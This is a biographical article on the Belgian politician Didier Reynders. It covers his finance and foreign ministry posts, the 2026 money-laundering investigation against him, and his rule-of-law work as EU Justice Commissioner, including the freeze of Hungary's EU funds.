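# Didier Reynders: Belgian minister and European Commissioner for Justice

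## From Liège to the finance ministry and the party leadership, 1958 to 2011

Didier Reynders, a Belgian liberal politician, was born in Liège on 6 August 1958. He sat in every federal government from July 1999 to November 2019. He was finance minister for the first twelve years, and from 2004 to 2011 he also led the Reformist Movement (MR), the French-speaking liberal party. He then served as European Commissioner for Justice from December 2019 until 30 November 2024. In October 2025 a Belgian investigating judge charged him with money laundering in a case about cash deposits from 2008 onwards. Under Belgian law, the charge makes him a formal suspect. Reynders denies it and is presumed innocent.

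Most of the dates below come from his official 2019 CV (European Parliament, *Didier Reynders*) and his archived profile (European Commission, *Didier Reynders*).

| Office | Dates |
|---|---|
| Chairman of the national railway company, SNCB | 1986–1991 |
| Member of the Chamber of Representatives | from 1992 |
| Minister of Finance | 12 July 1999 – 6 December 2011 |
| Deputy Prime Minister | 18 July 2004 – 2019 |
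| Leader of the Reformist Movement | 2004–2011 |
| Minister of Foreign Affairs | 6 December 2011 – 30 November 2019 |
| Minister of Defence | 9 December 2018 – 30 November 2019 |
| European Commissioner for Justice | 1 December 2019 – 30 November 2024 |

Belgian parties are divided by language, with separate Dutch-speaking and French-speaking parties for liberals, socialists and Christian democrats. Outside Brussels, voters can normally choose only among the parties of one language, so no party comes near a majority, and every federal government is a coalition of parties from both language groups. Forming one can take months and usually starts with the king appointing an informateur, a politician who explores which parties could govern together. A finance minister needs the other coalition parties' consent for any tax law, so Reynders made the decisions described below with his coalition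 partners, who until late 2007 were mainly the Flemish liberals and the two socialist parties.

A European Commissioner, unlike a national minister, belongs to the EU's executive, the European Commission. The Commission proposes EU laws, which the European Parliament and the member states' ministers then adopt. It can also take a country to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to apply them. The two main kinds of EU law are regulations, which apply directly in every member state, and directives, which each country must first write into its own law.

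### Early career

Reynders studied law at the University of Liège, where he assisted the constitutional lawyer François Perin while a student, and graduated in 1981. He practised as a lawyer until 1985, then ran the local government department of the Walloon Region's ministry. He became chairman of the railways in 1986, when he was 27 or 28. In 1987 and 1988 he was also chief of staff to Jean Gol, the French-speaking liberal who was then deputy prime minister and justice minister.

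The CVs differ on the job that followed. The European Parliament's CV and the College of Europe's *Didier Reynders*, an English CV from his years as foreign minister, list him as chairman of the "National Society of Airways" (*Société nationale des voies aériennes*) from 1991 to 1993. The World Economic Forum's *Didier Reynders* lists him as chairman of Sabena, the national airline, in the same years. *Voies aériennes* are air routes, and a state body with nearly that name, the Régie des voies aériennes, ran air traffic control and Brussels airport. The Sabena entry looks like a mistake, probably in translation.

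In 1992 Reynders took a seat in the Chamber of Representatives, the lower house of parliament, and became vice-chairman of his party, then called the PRL. From 1995 he led its parliamentary group. The liberals had been out of federal government since 1988. They returned in July 1999 under the Flemish liberal Guy Verhofstadt, in a coalition with socialists and greens, and Reynders became finance minister, his first ministerial post.

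Reynders chaired the Eurogroup, the meeting of the euro countries' finance ministers, throughout 2001, the last year before euro notes and coins came into use. He also chaired the council of all EU finance ministers in the second half of 2001 and again in the second half of 2010.

### The 2001 income tax reform

Belgium taxed work heavily. In June 2001 Reynders told the Chamber's finance committee that taxes and social contributions had come to 45.9% of GDP in 1998, against an EU average of 41.3%. He said they took 57% of what an employer paid for an average worker, the highest share among fifteen European countries. The figures appear in the committee's report, *Wetsontwerp houdende hervorming van de personenbelasting* (Chambre des représentants, 2001).

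He traced the gap to the public debt. Interest on it cost Belgium 7.5% of GDP, about three points more than its neighbours and other EU members paid. Taxes had probably risen over the years to cover the difference, and he argued that they could fall now that the debt was shrinking. The government expected debt to fall to 88.7% of GDP by about 2005.

The bill itself, the Chambre des représentants' *Projet de loi portant réforme de l'impôt des personnes physiques* (2001), had four aims. The largest was to lower tax on earnings, and for this the government proposed to:

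- abolish the top rates of 52.5% and 55%, leaving 50% as the highest;
- widen the middle tax brackets, a change that reached 83% of taxpayers;
- raise the standard deduction for work expenses on the first slice of income from 20% to 25%;
- pay people on low earnings a tax credit of €500 a year, in cash if they owed less tax than that.

The other aims were equal treatment of married and cohabiting couples, more relief for children, and tax breaks for saving energy and for commuting without a car. The measures took effect in stages between the tax years 2002 and 2005. Reynders put the total at 134.5 billion Belgian francs, or about €3.3 billion a year. *The 2001 Belgian Tax Reform* (Orsini, 2005) cites an estimate that this was almost a tenth of income tax revenue.

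Cantillon, Kerstens and Verbist (2001), in *De verdelingseffecten van het ontwerp van fiscale hervorming (Plan-Reynders)*, modelled the effects of Reynders's tax reform plan using a survey of 4,632 households. They found that 82% of households would pay less tax. Most of the rest were pensioners, people on benefits and people too poor to file a return, so only about a quarter of households in the poorest tenth of the population would gain anything. The average gain in that tenth would be 11,000 francs a year (about €270), compared with 63,000 francs (about €1,560) in the richest tenth.

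The gains would be more even as a share of income, about 3% for the poorest and richest households and up to 4.3% just above the middle. The tax system would become more progressive because richer households would pay a larger share of the total. But it would also raise much less money and therefore redistribute less, so inequality after tax would rise very slightly. These results are for the plan as it stood in spring 2001 and assume that nobody would work more or less because of it. Orsini tested that assumption for women living in couples, the group with the most room to take up work, and found a moderate response, spread across the income range rather than concentrated among the low-paid.

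The sharper criticism concerned the budget. Abreu's *Income tax reform in Belgium*, a 2004 paper for the European Commission's economics department, put the yearly cost of the cuts at 1.3% of GDP, or 1.6% including the abolition of an older crisis surcharge. The government planned no savings to offset this. Abreu compared simulations from three economic models, which gave fairly similar results. By 2007 the cuts would raise GDP by 0.7% to 0.8% and employment by 1.1% to 1.5%, and would add 1.3% of GDP to the deficit. Extra growth would therefore recover roughly a fifth of the lost revenue.

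The government had designed the cuts expecting growth of 2.5% a year, but the economy grew by only 0.7% in 2001. Three years later the debt was still close to 100% of GDP, so the argument from falling debt that Reynders had made in committee looked much weaker. The cuts did, however, support demand during the slump.

### The 2004 tax amnesty

Many Belgians kept undeclared savings abroad, often in Luxembourg. The Chambre des représentants' *Projet de loi instaurant une declaration liberatoire unique* (2003), a bill of October 2003, allowed individuals who had held such money in a foreign bank or brokerage before 1 June 2003 to declare it at any time in 2004. They paid 9% of the sum, or 6% if they invested the rest for at least three years. In return, the state dropped all claims to back taxes, social contributions and fines on the money, and gave up criminal prosecution. The government described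 the scheme as a way to compensate the Treasury for its loss and insisted that it was not an amnesty because taxpayers paid something, though almost everyone else called it one.

Declarations came in slowly at first. Expatica (2004) reported in October that the government had hoped to raise €850 million, that Reynders had cut the target over the summer to between €250 million and €300 million, and that the banks thought even this was optimistic. *Belgium's Permanent Regularization Procedure*, by Quaghebeur and Coel, reports that three-quarters of the declarations arrived in December. In total, 18,543 people declared €5.7 billion and paid just under €500 million, about 60% of the original projection and well above the reduced one.

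Quaghebeur and Coel, two Brussels tax lawyers, attributed the rush mostly to timing, because from July 2005 a new EU directive would require most member states to report interest payments to the saver's home country and the others to withhold tax on them. They also thought that most tax evaders had not come forward. According to the National Bank, private individuals had brought home about €17.8 billion, three times what they declared. Many appeared to have put the money in insurance products and funds until the tax office's five-year time limit expired.

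Opponents attacked the scheme as unfair to honest taxpayers. Pieter De Crem, a Flemish Christian democrat in opposition, was among those who asked the constitutional court, then called the Cour d'arbitrage, to strike it down. Someone who had hidden €100,000 of earnings could now settle for €9,000 or €6,000, while a colleague who declared the same income had paid tax at rates between 25% and 55%. In *Arrêt n° 72/2005* (2005), the court accepted that this was unequal treatment but rejected the challenge. It said that Parliament had wide discretion, that checking each person's history would have been expensive and discouraged people from taking part, and that the state might otherwise have collected nothing where the time limit had passed. It added that regularising illegal conduct is reasonable only as a one-off.

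Reynders had kept to that position when the banks asked for six more months, telling the finance committee in January 2005 that the deadline for declarations would stand (Chambre des représentants, 2005). But that December parliament adopted a permanent procedure for declaring hidden income. It was far less generous, since people had to pay the normal tax rate, with a surcharge on investment income from July 2006. The higher charge partly answers the judges' objection and also explains why people made only 214 applications, covering €33 million, in roughly the first three months.

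### The notional interest deduction

A company can raise money from lenders or from shareholders. It can deduct the interest it pays on loans from its taxable profit, but not the dividends it pays to shareholders, so tax law favours debt. Belgium's notional interest deduction, enacted in a law of 22 June 2005, was meant to narrow this gap by letting companies deduct a fictitious interest payment on their own capital. Malherbe and Vettori, in *Deducting Interest on Equity Capital*, knew of only one parallel, in Brazil.

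The other motive was tax competition. According to Mondaq's *International Tax Planning*, several countries that had just joined the EU, including Cyprus and Hungary, taxed companies at much lower rates. Belgium was also losing its "coordination centres", a favourable tax regime for multinationals' finance arms, which the European Commission had ruled unlawful state aid in 2003.

The formula in FPS Finance's *Notional interest deduction*, the ministry's own guide, is short:

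deduction = notional interest rate × adjusted equity

"Adjusted" means that the company first subtracts certain items, such as shareholdings in other companies, from its capital. Suppose a multinational puts €100,000 of capital into a Belgian subsidiary, which lends the money to a sister company abroad at 4%, earning €4,000 in interest. At the Belgian tax rate of the time, 33.99%, the subsidiary would owe €1,360 without the deduction. With a notional rate of 3%, it deducts €3,000 and owes €340 on the remaining €1,000, an effective rate of 8.5% on its earnings.

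Critics disliked that the sister company in the example can also deduct the full €4,000 of interest in its own country, so the group gains in both countries without building or hiring anything in Belgium. Investment Executive reported an expected cost to the Treasury of €600 million, which the government's supporters hoped new investment would offset. By 2008 the tax administration was issuing instructions against alleged abuse, according to Mondaq's *Brussels to the Point*, and Elio Di Rupo, the socialist who became prime minister in December 2011, proposed to curtail the deduction. From 2018 companies could claim it only on increases in their capital, and Belgium has since abolished it. There was a respectable case for the original idea of treating debt and equity alike, but giving the deduction on all existing capital rewarded companies for money they had already invested.

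### Fortis and Dexia

The bank rescues involved far larger sums and had to be arranged much faster. Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch bank and insurer, had joined in buying the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in 2007 and could no longer raise enough cash when markets froze the following year. On 28 September 2008 the Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg governments agreed to invest €11.2 billion. Belgium contributed €4.7 billion in return for just under half of Fortis's Belgian bank.

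The deal lasted less than a week. The Dutch state bought the Dutch businesses outright for €16.8 billion, and Belgium paid another €4.7 billion for the rest of Fortis Bank and arranged to pass three-quarters of it to the French bank BNP Paribas. Depositors kept their money, but shareholders lost nearly everything and objected that the government had broken up and sold their company without asking them. In December 2008 the Brussels Court of Appeal suspended the sale, agreeing that shareholders should have had a vote. Prime Minister Yves Leterme resigned within days over allegations that government staff had tried to influence the judges. Reynders kept the finance ministry in the next cabinet. Shareholders voted the sale down in February 2009 and accepted an amended version in April.

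Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that lent to local authorities, had financed long-term loans with short-term borrowing. Two days after the first Fortis deal, it needed €6.4 billion of new capital from the Belgian, French and Luxembourg authorities and existing shareholders. It then needed state guarantees on its debts, but these measures were not enough. In October 2011, as the euro crisis cut the value of Dexia's government bonds, Belgium bought the group's Belgian retail bank for €4 billion and renamed it Belfius the following year.

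What remained of Dexia kept running on guaranteed loans of up to €90 billion. Belgium took on 60.5% of the guarantee, about €54 billion or roughly a seventh of its annual GDP, which was a heavy share for a country so much smaller than France. The permanent guarantee the governments agreed on after Reynders had left the ministry cut Belgium's share to about 51%.

### Leading the Reformist Movement

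Reynders rose in the party after Louis Michel, its dominant figure, left the federal government for the European Commission in July 2004. Reynders took over as deputy prime minister that month. Later that year he succeeded Antoine Duquesne as leader of the MR, which the PRL and its allies had formed in 2002, and he stayed on as finance minister. Holding both posts gave him unusual influence, because Belgian party leaders choose their party's ministers and negotiate its coalition agreements.

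In the federal election of 10 June 2007, the MR won 23 of the 150 seats in the Chamber and the Socialist Party (PS) won 20, so for the first time in decades the socialists were not the largest French-speaking party. Three days later King Albert II made Reynders informateur. He reported in early July, but the talks that followed stalled over Flemish demands to move more powers from the federal state to the regions, which the French-speaking parties resisted. By Christmas Belgium had only an interim government. Leterme, whose Flemish Christian democrats had won more seats than the MR, then became prime minister, and Reynders remained finance minister.

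His position in the party then weakened. After the 2009 regional elections, the MR was left out of the governments of both Wallonia and Brussels, and in the federal election of June 2010 it fell to 18 seats while the PS rose to 26. A group around Charles Michel, Louis Michel's son, blamed Reynders for the defeats and objected to his serving as both party leader and deputy prime minister. Reynders gave up the leadership, and in January 2011 the members elected Charles Michel over Reynders's ally Daniel Bacquelaine.

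On 2 February 2011, after several negotiators had failed to form a government following the 2010 election, the king appointed Reynders informateur for the second time. He reported on 16 February and continued until 1 March but did not find a coalition. Di Rupo eventually formed a government, which included the MR, 541 days after the election. Reynders moved from finance to foreign affairs on 6 December 2011.

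## Foreign and defence minister, and the money-laundering case

Reynders was foreign minister for almost eight years, first under Di Rupo and from October 2014 under Charles Michel, who had succeeded Reynders as party leader. Michel's coalition combined the MR with three Flemish parties, the largest of which was the nationalist N-VA.

A Belgian foreign minister needs the regions' consent for any treaty that affects their powers. In October 2016, Wallonia refused to let Belgium sign CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada, which delayed the agreement for the whole EU by about two weeks. To end the deadlock, Belgium promised to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the agreement's special tribunal for investors was compatible with EU law. Reynders filed the request in September 2017, and the court ruled in April 2019 that the tribunal was compatible.

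### At the United Nations

Belgium sat on the 47-member UN Human Rights Council from 2016 to 2018. In June 2018 the General Assembly elected it to the Security Council for 2019 and 2020, with 181 votes. Reynders had campaigned for the seat, but it was uncontested by the time of the vote because Israel, the third candidate for the two Western seats, had withdrawn a month earlier. There, Belgium, Germany and Kuwait drafted the resolutions on humanitarian aid to Syria. In September 2019 the three proposed a ceasefire in Idlib, the last large area held by rebels. Twelve of the Security Council's fifteen members supported it, but Russia and China vetoed it.

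In April 2017 the UN's Economic and Social Council held a secret ballot and elected Saudi Arabia, with 47 of 54 votes, to the Commission on the Status of Women, which sets UN policy on women's rights. Belgium's vote in favour caused Reynders more trouble at home than any other vote. When it became public, he expressed regret, and Michel told parliament that the government would argue for a no if the vote could be held again. Saudi Arabia would have won without Belgium's support, so the damage was mostly to Belgium's reputation as a defender of women's rights. Five months later Belgium helped sponsor a Human Rights Council resolution that set up an expert inquiry into abuses by all sides in Yemen, including the Saudi-led coalition.

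### Interest on frozen Libyan assets

In 2011 the Security Council ordered states to freeze the foreign assets of Libya's sovereign wealth fund, the Libyan Investment Authority. About €16 billion of these assets were in Belgium, mostly at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks. From 2012 Euroclear kept the capital frozen but paid out the interest and dividends, commonly estimated at about €2 billion by 2017.

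The Belgian Treasury, a department of the finance ministry, had allowed these payments in October 2012, relying on an EU reading of the sanctions. The Security Council had eased the sanctions in September 2011 but kept the freeze on assets already blocked by then. Under the EU reading, income those assets earned afterwards was not frozen. But the UN's panel of experts on Libya found in a September 2018 report that the payments broke the sanctions. The panel had a strong textual argument, because the original resolution allowed banks to add interest to frozen accounts only if the interest was frozen too.

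Reynders answered that the Treasury had taken the decision after he left the finance ministry, when Steven Vanackere was minister. The Treasury's letter does date from after his departure, but the EU interpretation went back to the autumn of 2011, when he was still finance minister. As foreign minister, he also shared responsibility for how Belgium applied UN sanctions while Euroclear was paying out the money.

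### The defence ministry

Reynders became defence minister when the N-VA's ministers left the government on 9 December 2018 over a UN agreement on migration, which the party opposed and Michel insisted on supporting. He replaced Sander Loones, who had held the post for less than a month. Michel resigned on 18 December, and Reynders spent the rest of his time in the post in a caretaker government, which by convention avoids major new decisions. The government had already made the largest defence decision of those years in October, when it chose to buy 34 F-35 fighter aircraft.

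By then Reynders was looking for a post abroad. In June 2019 he lost the election for secretary general of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, by 159 votes to 105. The government then nominated him to the European Commission.

### The 2019 allegations

In 2019, Nicolas Ullens made public his accusations against Reynders, the year after he left his job as an inspector at State Security, Belgium's civilian intelligence service. According to Belga's *Former EU Commissioner Didier Reynders under investigation for money laundering*, he alleged corruption and money laundering involving several projects, including arms deals and the construction of the Belgian embassy in Kinshasa. Reynders denied wrongdoing, and the Brussels prosecutors dropped the matter for lack of evidence in September 2019, days before his confirmation hearing in the European Parliament.

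Journalists also had trouble substantiating the story. Cochez (2026) recalls in *Hoe de zaak-Reynders ons democratisch bestel op de proef stelt* that the Belgian investigative site Apache filmed a long interview with Ullens in 2019 but decided not to use the footage and reported only claims it could support. Prosecutors lacked information that later became central. ING, Reynders's bank, had begun asking him about cash deposits in 2018 but had not told the authorities.

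### The lottery's report

The present case began at a Texaco petrol station in Uccle, in the south of Brussels, near Reynders's home. In 2021 the National Lottery noticed a customer there who regularly spent large amounts of cash, often €3,000, on e-tickets, according to the German-language broadcaster BRF. E-tickets are vouchers sold in shops for the lottery's online games.

The lottery traced most of the vouchers to two player accounts, and the consultancy KPMG reviewed the findings. The report reached the federal prosecutor in March 2022, according to The Brussels Times' *Didier Reynders: National Lottery and Georges-Louis Bouchez have their say*. The lottery said it then left the accounts open because closing them could have hampered the investigation. The accounts reportedly belonged to Reynders and his wife. Schickler and Jones (2024) of Euronews put the couple's joint spending at nearly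 €50,000 in one year.

The National Lottery was exempt from the rule that requires casinos and betting shops to report suspicious transactions to Belgium's financial intelligence unit, the CFI. A bill submitted to the Chambre des représentants in January 2025 proposed to end the exemption. The EU's new anti-money-laundering law, adopted in 2024, also makes an exception for national lotteries (Schickler, 2024, *Alleged Reynders lottery scam exempted from EU’s new money laundering rules*). Reynders was a Commissioner at the time, but the Commission's work on that law belonged to the financial services portfolio, not his.

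### How lottery tickets could launder money

Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look as if they came from a lawful source. With lottery vouchers it could work as follows:

1. Someone buys vouchers in a shop with cash.
2. They load the vouchers onto an online account and play.
3. They transfer the winnings to a bank account, where the money arrives as a payment from the lottery.

The method is expensive. According to Magyar Nemzet's *How the former Belgian EU commissioner allegedly laundered one million euros* (2024), ordinary lottery games return about 45% of stakes to players and scratch cards between 69% and 78%. On those figures, €10,000 in cash would on average come back as €4,500 from ordinary games, or €6,900 to €7,800 from scratch cards. (The paper was close to the Hungarian government, with which Reynders had clashed as Commissioner, but the payout rates do not depend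 on its view of him.)

The lottery purchases alone prove little, because an enthusiastic gambler would have much the same purchase record. Investigators are also interested in the timing. Belga's *Didier Reynders placed under suspicion of money laundering* and The Brussels Times' *Protecting Didier Reynders?* (2025) both report that Reynders turned to lottery products after ING had questioned him about his cash deposits.

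### The sums

The cash deposits are much larger than the lottery money. Early reports put them at about €700,000 between 2008 and 2018. In May 2026 the Brussels public prosecutor gave exact figures going back to 2001, which The Brussels Times reproduced in *ING Belgium pays €1.6 million settlement in Didier Reynders money laundering case*.

| Figures | Cash paid into ING | Lottery money | Total |
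|---|---|---|---|
| Press reports, 2025 (Belga) | about €700,000, 2008–2018 | about €200,000 over five years | about €900,000 |
| Public prosecutor, May 2026 (The Brussels Times) | €836,500 in 245 deposits, 2001–2017 | €202,491 in 779 transfers, 2017–2024 | €1,038,991 |

The average cash deposit in the prosecutor's figures was about €3,400 and the average lottery transfer about €260. The longer period probably explains most of the difference in the cash totals. Some outlets treat the lottery money as payments that passed through the bank account, while Cochez describes it as money spent on gambling. The distinction matters because a player who stakes €200,000 normally gets back much less.

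According to the prosecutor's dates, Reynders made all the cash deposits while he was a Belgian minister, for roughly the first ten years as finance minister. The lottery transfers began when he was foreign minister and continued through his term at the Commission. He had been politically responsible for the National Lottery until 2011, well before the transfers began.

### Searches and charges

ING reported the deposits to the CFI in late 2023, after the lottery's report had set off an investigation. The bank's report was more detailed, according to De Standaard, as cited in Brussels Signal's *Reynders subject of second report about alleged money laundering* (2024).

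Police searched several properties, including Reynders's homes, and questioned him on 3 December 2024, three days after he left the Commission. According to Belga, the authorities had waited because his office gave him immunity. EU law gives Commissioners immunity only for their official acts, but the Commission itself lifts this immunity, so a request would have alerted his colleagues to the case. The police found about €7,000 in cash. Le Soir wrote that this was not "necessarily problematic" for a man of his means, according to Brussels Signal's *Belgian police seize around €7,000 in cash in raids* (2024).

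Investigators questioned Reynders again on 16 October 2025, and the investigating judge charged him with money laundering. They also questioned his wife, a retired magistrate, but the judge did not charge her. One Brussels Times article dates the charge against Reynders to November 2024, which must be an error, since the searches had not yet taken place.

About four months later the judge charged two of Reynders's associates. Jean-Claude Fontinoy had worked for him for decades and had chaired the national railway company. Olivier Theunissen is an antique dealer in the Sablon district of Brussels. Police had searched his gallery and home in June 2025, according to Belga's *Two associates of Didier Reynders charged in money laundering investigation*. Brussels Signal reported that investigators had shown witnesses photographs of furniture and artworks that they believed the three men had handled.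 All three deny wrongdoing.

Reports disagree about what Fontinoy is accused of. Brussels Signal reported the charge as money laundering. The Brussels Times' *Two prominent Belgian figures face trial over accusations of corruption* (2026), a later and more specific account, gives the charges as criminal association and forgery. It says detectives suspect him of trying to supply false documents about purchases and resales of art to account for some of Reynders's cash. This allegation, which no court has yet tested, is potentially the most serious for Reynders himself, because his explanation of the money relies on such sales.

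### ING's settlement

Banks must report transactions they suspect are linked to crime and monitor politicians' accounts especially closely. In 2018, ING had questions about Reynders's deposits, but it did not report them until 2023. After the case became public, the National Bank of Belgium asked ING for an explanation. It saw signs of possible complicity in money laundering and filed a complaint in April 2025.

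The Brussels public prosecutor, Julien Moinil, opened a separate investigation into whether the bank had protected its client. According to Le Soir, anti-corruption police questioned former and current ING executives as suspects.

On 5 May 2026 the prosecutor's office announced that ING had paid €1.6 million to settle the case, the most the office could ask for under the criminal code. The office said its investigation had confirmed the National Bank's findings. The payment ended the proceedings against the bank but was not an admission of guilt. Two former employees were still waiting to learn whether they would face prosecution. ING said it had since strengthened its controls, according to Brussels Signal's *ING Belgium settles for €1.6 million in Didier Reynders alleged money laundering* (2026).

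The settlement is good evidence that ING handled the account badly, but much weaker evidence against Reynders. He was not a party to it, and a bank has to report a suspicious deposit even if the money later turns out to be legitimate.

### The leaked messages

On 23 October 2026 the news site EUobserver published extracts from WhatsApp messages that Reynders exchanged between 2019 and 2023 with Hugues Brulin, a senior State Security official who had advised his ministerial office in 2015. Police had found the messages during the search of Reynders's home. Kaufmann (2026) summarised the article for the Hungarian site 444.

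In the messages, Brulin offered to help with a "counterattack" against Ullens. In December 2022 he told Reynders that "work" on reorganising the service's management was largely finished, and Reynders congratulated him. Five current and former intelligence officers told EUobserver that this "work" meant burying an inquiry into Reynders's alleged corruption and links with Russia, and sources said three officers who worked on the inquiry had lost their positions. EUobserver could not independently verify these claims.

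Reynders denies wrongdoing. His lawyers did not answer EUobserver's questions about interference, and Brulin, State Security and the Brussels prosecutors declined to comment. The published extracts of the messages suggest that Reynders had a close relationship with an official whose service had reason to be interested in him. Cochez reads the messages as serious evidence that Reynders worked closely with hostile foreign powers, which goes well beyond what the extracts establish. Reynders is charged with money laundering, not with espionage or interference with the intelligence service.

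### Fontinoy's separate trial

Fontinoy also faces a corruption case in which Reynders is not a defendant. It concerns events in 2023 and 2024 involving SFPIM International, a branch of the federal state investment company that Fontinoy chaired. According to Le Soir, as reported by The Brussels Times on 2 October 2026, prosecutors suspect Fontinoy and his adviser Thierry Denuit of hiding payments connected with an application for public financing. The money allegedly reached Denuit through a non-profit gastronomy association. Fontinoy told the paper that he did not understand what he was accused of, and Denuit's lawyer declined to comment.

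The Brussels Times expected the trial in November. BRF's *Korruptionsermittlungen bei föderaler Investitionsgesellschaft SFPIM* (2026) described the same step more cautiously, as submitting a first part of the investigation to the criminal court. No verdict had been reported by early December 2026.

### Reynders's defence and the route to a trial

Reynders says the money came from legitimate sources, including sales of art and antiques. He reportedly gave ING a similar explanation when the bank questioned him, and in December 2024 he described the funds as part of his private wealth. His lawyer said that month that Reynders "disputes the criminal qualification given to the facts", according to Belga's *National Lottery on Reynders allegations*. That wording would allow him to accept that the transactions took place while denying that they were a crime.

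The origin of the cash is therefore the main issue. Belgian courts can convict someone of money laundering without identifying the crime that produced the money, but only if they can rule out any lawful origin. Genuine records of art sales could defeat the charge for the sums they cover. If investigators can show that such records are false, the defence would be weaker, but prosecutors would still have to rule out other lawful sources.

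Under article 103 of the constitution, a court of appeal tries ministers for offences committed in the exercise of their office, even after they have left it. The prosecutor general at that court leads the case and needs permission from the Chamber of Representatives to request a trial. An investigating judge can charge a former minister without that permission.

The Brussels prosecutor general's office has handled the Reynders case from the start, while Moinil's office dealt with ING. But paying cash into a private account is not obviously an official act, and the last five years of lottery transfers came after Reynders left the Belgian government. His lawyers and the prosecutors may well disagree about which court should hear which part of the case.

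In early December 2026 the investigation was still open. Reynders remained charged, and no trial had begun.

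## Commissioner for Justice: the rule of law and data protection

Belgium's caretaker government nominated Reynders to the Commission in August 2019, and the Commission's incoming president, Ursula von der Leyen, gave him the justice portfolio. In written answers before his public hearing in the European Parliament, he named monitoring the rule of law as his top priority, according to Agence Europe's *Monitoring Rule of law, Didier Reynders' top priority*. The rule of law is the principle that governments act under law and answer to independent courts. As foreign minister, Reynders had already proposed, with Germany, that EU governments regularly review one another's legal systems.

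At the hearing on 2 October 2019, he promised an annual review of every member state, not only those already in dispute with Brussels. He also backed making EU funding depend on respect for the rule of law. He promised to make sure that member states fully applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data since 2018.

The session ended with applause, according to Agence Europe's *Didier Reynders' mastery of legal issues convinced MEPs*. The corruption allegations that prosecutors had just dropped did Reynders little visible damage. European Interest reported that Esteban González Pons of the European People's Party, the largest group and a rival of the liberals, praised his clear answers.

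Reynders shared most of his powers over the rule of law. Věra Jourová, the Czech vice-president for values and transparency, coordinated the Commission's work on it, while Reynders ran the department that wrote the annual reports and prepared many of the court cases. Johannes Hahn, the budget commissioner, led on suspending EU funds, and Reynders supplied much of the legal assessment. The Commission takes its formal decisions collectively, so Reynders could be outvoted. Some of the most important sanctions also needed a vote by the member states' ministers in the Council.

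### The annual rule-of-law report

The Commission published its first report on 30 September 2020. It has a chapter on each member state, covering the same four subjects:

- the justice system, including the independence of judges and the length of proceedings;
- the fight against corruption;
- media freedom and pluralism;
- other checks on power, such as constitutional courts, ombudsmen and the way parliament makes laws.

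Each government answers a questionnaire, and Commission officials invite evidence from judges' associations, journalists and campaign groups. The officials then hold meetings in each country (online in the first year, because of the pandemic) and draw on the work of other bodies, particularly the Council of Europe. Governments can correct factual errors in a draft chapter, but the Commission decides what to publish.

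The first two reports described problems without telling governments what to do about them. From July 2022 the Commission added recommendations for each country and checked the following year whether the government had acted on them. It found that governments had fully or partly followed 65% of the 2022 recommendations by 2023, and 68% of the 2023 ones by 2024. Those figures somewhat overstate compliance, since "partly" can cover a bill that parliament has yet to pass. The recommendations are not binding, but they made it easier to hold a government to a specific promise and gave the Commission material for decisions about money.

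### Hungary's money

Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had governed since 2010 and brought much of the state under his party's influence. The EU withheld money from his government under three sets of rules, which press reports often confuse.

| Rules | Money | Main concern | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionality regulation | €6.3 billion, suspended in December 2022 | Corruption affecting EU funds | The Council, on a Commission proposal |
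| Common Provisions Regulation | About €10.2 billion, released in December 2023 | Independence of the courts | The Commission |
| Pandemic recovery fund | €5.8 billion in grants, plus loans | Both, through 27 required reforms | The Commission, after consulting member states |

A new instrument, the conditionality regulation, took effect in January 2021. It allows the EU to suspend payments when breaches of the rule of law harm its budget, or seriously risk harming it, in a sufficiently direct way. The Commission therefore has to show a link to EU money, for example that prosecutors fail to pursue fraud; weak courts alone are not enough. The Council decides by a qualified majority, normally 55% of member states representing 65% of the population, so no single government can block a suspension.

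Hungary and Poland challenged the regulation in the EU's Court of Justice, which upheld it in February 2022. In April the Commission opened a procedure against Hungary over public contracts and corruption. In September it proposed suspending 65% of the money in three regional funding programmes, about €7.5 billion. Hungary promised 17 reforms, including a new anti-corruption authority, and in December the Council settled on 55%, or €6.3 billion (Eunews, 2024). The Council also barred new EU grants to Hungary's "public interest trusts", the foundations that run many of its universities. Several trusts had politicians from the governing party on their boards.

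The €10.2 billion fell under a different procedure, set out in the Common Provisions Regulation, which governs regional and several other EU funds. Under this regulation, a country must meet certain standing conditions before the Commission reimburses its spending. One concerns fundamental rights, and the Commission had held that Hungary failed it partly because its courts were not independent enough. In May 2023 Hungary passed a law that gave a council of judges more power over court administration. On 13 December the Commission accepted that the reforms met the condition's requirements on judicial independence.

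EU leaders were due to meet the next day to decide on membership talks and €50 billion in aid for Ukraine, both of which Orbán opposed. He left the room while the others approved the talks, and blocked the aid until February 2024. Many MEPs concluded that the Commission had bought his cooperation. The Commission's spokesman replied that Hungary had submitted all the evidence required, according to Eunews (2024). The Commission also denied any link with Ukraine.

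Parliament sued the Commission in March 2024. In February 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the judges to annul the release. In the *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), she argued that reforms must be in force and working in practice before the Commission pays, and that the Commission must show how a country has met each condition. Daniel Freund (2026), a Green MEP who helped start the lawsuit, said the opinion confirmed that the release was politically motivated. Ćapeta's main objections were that the Commission had paid too early and explained itself too poorly. Those failings do not prove that the release was a bribe, although the timing was certainly suspicious.

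Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar, who had campaigned on recovering the EU funds. The lawsuit threatened Magyar's government, because an annulment could require Hungary to repay money. In June he said he would ask the European Parliament to withdraw the lawsuit, according to Reuters' *Hungary urges EU parliament to drop lawsuit over funds release* (2026). In August, eucrim's register entry for the case, *Case C-225/24*, still showed no judgment.

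The other two blocks have largely ended. In October 2026 the Council lifted the 2022 suspension and the ban on grants to the trusts after Magyar's government adopted anti-corruption reforms, as reported in Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026). The other €2.1 billion of the original €6.3 billion had probably expired, since suspended funds lapse after two years and Hungary lost about the first €1 billion at the end of 2024. On 20 November the Commission found that Hungary had met all but one of the conditions for a €10 billion payment from the recovery fund, according to Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026).

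The freeze did not persuade Orbán to make reforms on this scale. It may have helped Magyar, who could offer voters a concrete reward for changing the government, but voters also had many other reasons to vote against Orbán, including a stagnant economy.

### Poland

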